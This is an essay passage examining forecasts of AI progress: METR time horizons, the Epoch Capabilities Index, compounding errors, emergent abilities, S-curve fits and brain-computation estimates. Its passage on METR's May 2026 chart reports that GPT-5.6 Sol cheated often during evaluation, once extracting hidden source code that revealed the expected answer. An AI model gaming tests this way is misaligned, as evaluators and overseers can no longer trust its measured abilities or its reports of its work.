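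In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Plausible errors in those times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never shifted by more than 10 percent.

An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate more. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. If overestimates for long tasks had doubled Opus 4.5's reported horizon but left GPT-4's correct, the true doubling time would be 179 days. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

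The same proportional increase in task length may also not represent the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult the tasks are for AI from the models' results. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About 3 of the 6.5 doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fall in the range where difficulty hardly rises. This weakens the case that each doubling represents an equal advance, but makes the later doublings more impressive.

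The figures are least reliable for the best models. The forum post *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original data were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was 7 hours 11 minutes when based only on the tasks METR has kept private.

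A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubles.

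In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. It later had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is its usual rule, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at any of METR's growth rates since 2023.

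Newer results suggest that rapid growth has continued, at least on some tasks. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

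Another group measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon when it cannot write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it between 8 minutes and an hour. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra was well ahead of that trend, but they could not measure its horizon precisely either, because it did so well on their tasks.

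### A score that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used, has no tasks of its own. Most of the benchmarks behind it are useful for only a year or two before the leading models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

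C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues searched for the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, because some models were tested on several. If a 2023 model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a 2025 model only on a hard one, a model tested on both links them. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and the ECI uses the same method with larger units.

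The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the pace was already faster than before. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the scores to rise steadily over time.

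Ho and colleagues also compared their scores with METR's horizons and found that a simple formula predicts the horizons fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The next table starts from GPT-4's capability of 1.60 and adds 0.55 a year. The last column shows what a model with each capability would score on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and an α of 4.

| Year | Capability | Predicted time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
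|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 10% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 90% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 99% |

The same progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third and an S-curve in the fourth. The horizon grows about 7.6-fold each year, doubling roughly every four months. Someone who followed only the benchmark would conclude that progress had nearly stopped by year 3.

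METR's formula and the one behind the ECI are in fact the same, apart from a logarithm. If one replaces capability with e^C and difficulty with e^D, the second formula becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (e^D / e^C)^α),

which has exactly the form of METR's, with e^C in place of the horizon and e^D in place of the task's length. It fits the benchmark scores just as well as before, but capability measured as e^C grows exponentially, doubling about every 15 months. The scores therefore can't show whether capability "really" grows in a straight line or exponentially. METR's scale has the advantage that its unit, an hour of skilled work, means something outside the test.

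A change in the pace of progress is easier to establish than the shape of the curve, because it shows up on both scales. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report from November 2026 that used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In that report, scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, progress has accelerated even on the scale where it had followed a straight line, though the evidence so far comes from one company.

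### How small gains compound

A long task can have hundreds of steps, and one uncorrected mistake may ruin it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out what this means for task length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, never recovers from an error and is equally accurate throughout, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It therefore succeeds half the time at a length of

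n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |

The last improvement adds only 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, but it makes the tasks a model can manage five times as long. For small error rates, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If a company halved its models' error rate every seven months, task length would grow exponentially while scores on short questions slowly approached 100 percent. Someone who saw only those scores would think the company was getting diminishing returns on its spending.

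Real models break the formula's assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which words' numbers to add to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds. Accuracy declined partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones.

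Models that reason before answering did not have that weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Models have also become better at recovering from errors, which the formula leaves out. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, versus 2 of 32 for o1, a reasoning model released about a year later. The compounding effect of fewer errors per step is therefore only part of the reason horizons can grow so quickly.

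### Jumps that come from the scoring

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost all of a set of short arithmetic questions wrong, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

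Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 50 percent of the time scores 0.1 percent. At 70 percent per symbol it scores 3 percent, at 90 percent it scores 35 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. Accuracy per symbol improves throughout, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

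When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They then applied harsh scoring rules to image-recognition networks and produced apparent jumps where nobody had reported any.

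Wei replied that the strict score is often the right one for arithmetic, since an invoice with one wrong digit is useless to a customer. That is a good reason to care about the jump in scores, but it isn't evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

Schaeffer's explanation covers many of the jumps reported in 2022, but later work has found some jumps that gentler scoring does not remove. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text, regardless of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained identical small networks from different random starting points and found that, near the critical size, some learned a skill and others did not. Sudden gains can sometimes be partly predicted. Charlie Snell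 and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and in some cases could then predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

### Which exponential claims survive

The claim about computing is the most secure. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Calculations can be counted, so this doubling doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But computing is an input to AI, and its growth doesn't show how much ability results.

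The claim about task length also holds up for self-contained software tasks that a program can check, but it is much less certain for other work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried the same approach on tasks such as self-driving and visual computer use, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

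Even within software, the result depends on whose time one counts. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes might therefore be between 18 and 64 minutes if measured in maintainers' time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial, and the people timed on them too few and too similar to METR's staff, for the chart to reveal much about real work. His criticism is stronger against the horizon lengths than against their growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar rate to cleaner ones.

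Records from inside AI companies are a better measure of how well AI does real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI could complete were far shorter than METR's results suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A few months at one company can't establish a long-term rate, and slower growth may still be exponential. But the gap is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to whole jobs.

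The claim that intelligence grows exponentially has no such support, because nobody has a unit for measuring it. O'Neill and colleagues treat task length as capability and calculate that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 5,000-fold longer horizon is a gain of about 2.3 units, a little over twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can take over, since a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

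## Does AI progress come in steps?

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A series of steps can produce nearly the same line if each follows soon after the last, but the trend then continues only as long as new steps keep coming. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data may consist of two such steps, and that growth would soon level off without a third.

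### Fitting S-curves to METR's data

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that led METR's chart when they were released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had been slowing for eight months when they wrote. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve but put its inflection point far in the future.

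The two groups probably disagree because they measured errors differently. Kwa and colleagues worked with logarithms, so a 10 percent error counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so the early models barely affect their logistic curve, which mostly describes the last few models. If the curve gave GPT-3 a horizon of 1.5 minutes instead of 0.15, the mean squared error would rise by only about 0.1. If it were 10 percent off for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, the mean squared error would rise by about 17.

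They also built a model with two parts:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R).

Here h is the time horizon, B is the base model's ability before any reasoning training, and R is the quality of its trained reasoning, which is zero for models without such training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. When B and R each follow a logistic curve, the best fit puts B's inflection point on 21 November 2024 and R's on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning became the main driver at about the time that growth began to slow.

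| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 |
| Two parts, each logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 512 |
| Two parts, each exponential | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues warn that these errors are not comparable, because they fitted the curves by different criteria and some curves have more parameters than others. If γ₂ is zero, the two-part exponential model turns into METR's exponential, so it should fit at least as well if both were fitted by the same criterion. Yet its error in the table is eight times that of METR's exponential. The single logistic curve has the lowest error largely because it is the only one they chose by minimising that error.

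They also proved a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together, with their inflection points evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially until the first curve passes its inflection point. After that it keeps growing, but more slowly each time another curve flattens, and it levels off after the last. Suppose three technologies each start by improving at 10 percent a year. Their product at first grows by 33 percent a year, then by 21 percent, then by 10 percent, and finally stops growing.

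In the theorem, every technology is already improving at the start, so growth can only slow down, but METR's trend got steeper in 2024. The two-part model can reproduce this because the 1 in its formula lets reasoning have no effect until someone introduces it and then multiply the horizon. If a new technology arrived every two years and eventually multiplied the horizon by ten, the horizon would double about every seven months on average. This is close to Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, but unlike Kurzweil, Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that the next one will come.

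### How the forecasts fared

METR measured a time horizon of 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the date of the single curve's inflection point. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so this one should level off at roughly 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

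| Model | Released or tested | Horizon | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 times |

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data and 11 weeks before their preprint. METR measured its time horizon on the tasks they used, but the uncertainty range (1.8 to 20 hours) extends below the ceiling. METR measured the other two models on its enlarged suite. Switching to that suite lengthened Opus 4.5's horizon by only about 11 percent. Even if the switch had doubled Opus 4.6's horizon, half of that result would be 6 hours, well above the 3.4-hour ceiling. The data therefore refute the single logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025.

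They are less decisive about the two-part model, whose forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. That forecast was still too low. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 162 minutes, it would have reached about 5.6 hours by that July, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. However, METR's original exponential was too low for the same reason, and someone could refit the two-part model with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling.

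So far there is no sign of the predicted plateau. On 1 September 2026 the best ECI score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had scored on 9 June. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, somewhat above the 165.3 that Epoch AI's existing trend line gives for its release date, so the pause did not mean that progress had stopped. METR's November update, as Newsroom America reported it, also shows no sign of a plateau.

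Ge and colleagues presented their argument at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They still wrote that they were trying only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast. Their failed curve supports that point in a way, since two reasonable methods of fitting the same 15 horizons led to opposite conclusions.

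### What changed in 2024

The idea that reasoning added a second wave of growth has better support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024 fit these scores better than one. In that fit, scores rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new pace could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

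*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line also starts about 4.7 points higher, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the slower pace. On this description, AI capabilities jumped in 2024 and then improved at a faster rate than before.

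*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, questions whether training models to reason caused METR's faster trend, which began around February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until that September, and several models that were not trained to reason lie on the faster trend. The post also rules out training on people's ratings of answers as the cause, because OpenAI was already using that in 2022.

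The ECI scores of models without trained reasoning show the same problem:

| Period | Best model at the start and end | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 7.2 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | 0.8 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4.5 | 10.6 |

These models improved more in the last of the three years than in the first two combined, without any training in reasoning. One explanation is that GPT-4 was itself a step, so far ahead that other companies needed a year to catch up. Over all three years they gained an average of 6.3 points a year, so the burst in 2024 may only have made up for the flat year before it. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. GPT-4's 90 percent interval, for example, runs from about 115 to 133.

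Part of the change in METR's trend may come from its tasks. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and the leading models crossed most of that range in 2024. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February to 39 minutes for o1 in December. A modest improvement could therefore have looked like a large one. But this can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes, or why the ECI, which doesn't use task lengths, sped up.

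*METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to spending on reinforcement learning. A company that devotes 1 percent of its computing to reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to half, but after that it can increase it only about as fast as it buys computers. The post therefore predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

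If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the speed-up should be strongest on tasks where software can check the answers, and the evidence broadly fits this. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a situation that AI companies have not focused on in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

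### A step or an acceleration in 2026?

The question came up again when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the jump in its scores may come from a one-off increase in the computing used for training, since Mythos belongs to a new and larger tier of Anthropic's models. If so, later models would return to a slower pace. The post speculates that training took about 10²⁷ calculations, but notes that this is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict for a leading model anyway.

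METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 suggests a more lasting acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

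Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the public models alone, but argues that the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

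### How one invention can look like steady growth

Steps are easier to identify in the methods behind AI than in its scores. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers estimated that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

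Researchers started with a small transformer, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network used for language before 2017. The measured figure was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped.

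Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they reverted the transformer's later refinements, they found that the refinements had saved about the same percentage of computing at every size.

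The table below extends these results to the scale of training in 2023 and breaks down the total gain by change. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each change's share of the logarithm of the total. For example, two tenfold gains would each account for half of a hundredfold gain.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
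| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They conclude that progress in algorithms was more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with rare design changes separated by long periods of refinement. Earlier estimates of efficiency still rose fairly smoothly because companies used more computing every year, which increased the gains from the transformer. If computing grows about fourfold a year, a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year even without new inventions, while its advantage over a basic transformer stays at about twofold.

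This also means that a slowdown in buying computers would slow the apparent progress in algorithms. Most forecasts treat the two as separate.

The main weakness is that the result is extrapolated from small networks. The largest one Gundlach and colleagues trained in these comparisons had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model in 2023. The result also depends on how well they tuned the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better training data, which they did not test, may explain some of the gap. But the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25 percent in either direction. Their analysis stops in 2023, but they cite another estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much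 as using ten times more computing in initial training, which would make it a considerable step too.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in several dozen historical trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives, and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth:

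size of jump = (new record − value expected from the trend) / previous progress per year.

The researchers used logarithms for trends that had been exponential. They found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, along with dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons; the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which was far faster than any ship; and YBCO, a material discovered in 1987 that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier superconductors.

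Ten is a small number for so many trends over such long periods. AI Impacts also chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested they contained a jump, so a random selection would probably contain fewer jumps. Large jumps are therefore rare, but they happen, often when people start using a different physical principle or first try something that was already nearly possible.

AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, was a smaller jump than it is reputed to be. In 2012 it cut the winning error rate in the main image-recognition contest from 25.8 to 16.4 percent. The rate had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, so AlexNet made about four years of progress in one year at that pace. AI Impacts concluded that the jump was worth less than ten years of progress. Measured the same way, the step to reasoning models on the ECI was worth about nine months, and the title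 of the post on Mythos implies a lead of about six months.

These comparisons make a jump of decades' worth of AI progress look unlikely, but not impossible. They also show that a step can matter a great deal without being large by historical standards. A nine-month lead is short in bridge building, but METR's time horizon for AI has recently grown several-fold in that time.

### When might the next step come?

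The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people are too quick to predict that a trend will flatten. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he puts Ge and colleagues first in a list of premature S-curves, or sigmoids. Forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but each time it continued. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, as growth in the air speed record did when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation of engine.

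Where nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will typically last about as long again as it already has. Suppose a trend has lasted a years and that today is a random moment in its life. The chance that it ends within t more years is then

P = t / (a + t).

If the growth of AI began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or about 22 percent.

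His second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies the rule to the view that human-level AI needs a new approach. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so he puts the chance of an equally important advance at 50 percent within nine years and 25 percent within three, since 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end should therefore still take seriously the possibility of human-level AI around 2030.

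The answer depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. The next table applies the formula to several from Alexander's own list.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
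| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The formula also leaves out everything people know about AI research. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer network, it would have given a 50 percent chance of an equally important advance by 1985, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. A single case proves little, and he points out that the field now has far more researchers and may soon have AI to help them. But research can also get harder as it advances. His 25 percent is the chance of an advance as important as the transformer, which might not be enough to produce human-level AI.

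Alexander has a better argument that doesn't rely on Lindy's law. AI companies have had little reason to risk money on a new design while language models have kept improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, they could quickly test the many alternatives researchers have already proposed and train the best one on computers they already own. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went on scaling up.

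Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that finding a better design might be harder than it sounds. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs was much smaller at small scale, and a new design might even do worse than current ones until it is scaled up. In that case, companies would have to spend heavily on several candidates before they could tell which was best.

### The case for a different approach

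Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both think language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but they disagree about what should replace them. LeCun would keep deep learning and change what the network learns, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns to predict what will happen next and uses those predictions to plan. It would predict a simplified description of a scene and ignore details such as the movement of each leaf.

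Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which follows this design, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This result is promising but a long way from general intelligence.

LeCun has also argued that a language model must fail on long answers because small errors compound with every word. This argument has become less convincing because reasoning models often correct their own errors. His argument about the physical world is stronger, since AI has made much less progress with robots than with software.

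Marcus's main objection is that neural networks learn patterns from examples when they need general rules. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he gave it an odd number, its output still ended in 0. A person would have inferred the rule "the output equals the input", which works for any number. Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which can apply such a rule to new values.

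Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) supported Marcus. It paired a language model with a program that made logical deductions, and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But in 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without a separate deduction program. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* also appeared a year before GPT-4, and the best ECI score has risen by about 48 points since.

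Marcus can answer that many of today's systems are partly symbolic, because they write and run computer programs to solve problems. He argued this in 2025 about models that did better with such tools. If he is right, companies have already adopted part of the approach he recommended by giving language models access to existing software. That weakens the claim that neural networks alone produced recent progress, but it also weakens the case for expecting a long delay while researchers invent something new.

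## How do forecasts depend on brain science and on the definition?

To get a date for human-level AI by extending a trend, forecasters must also choose a target for AI to reach. For decades, they based that target on the brain, estimating how much computing it does and when machines could do as much. Many now choose a set of tests or jobs instead, and their dates depend heavily on which ones they choose.

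### How much computing does a brain do?

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood fairly well what it does. His calculation appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so to match the retina a computer has to perform

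1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec had earlier scaled up by number of neurons instead of by size, and he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that this gave 10¹³.

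In another paper from 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s. He was about right, because recent chips perform around 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000. That is far below Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ but close to Moravec's, although he counted instructions, which are not quite the same unit as calculations.

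Other estimates are higher still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum that the cortex might perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Schmidhuber guessed that ten billion brains together could not exceed 10³⁰, which allows each brain up to 10²⁰. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, going from 10¹³ to 10²⁰ operations per second at the same price takes about 31 years.

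The most thorough review is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. He considered four methods:

- **Simulating the mechanism.** Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
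- **Matching a function.** This is Moravec's method, which Carlsmith also applied to the visual cortex by comparing it with image-recognition networks.
- **Physical limits.** Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also a limit on its operations.
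- **Communication.** The amount of information that brain cells can send one another might indicate how much computing they do, but Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

He trusted the first method most. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10 percent. Both figures assume that someone has the right software, which Allen and Greaves thought would take longest to develop.

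Training a model also takes far more computing than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Knowing when computers will match the brain's speed therefore helps to forecast when human-style intelligence will arrive, but it isn't enough.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built on his work by asking when a company could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

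Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computing can produce general intelligence. There are several ways to count the computing that "trained" the brain, and she called each one a biological anchor. Epoch AI summarises how much computing each anchor implies for 2020 methods and how much weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
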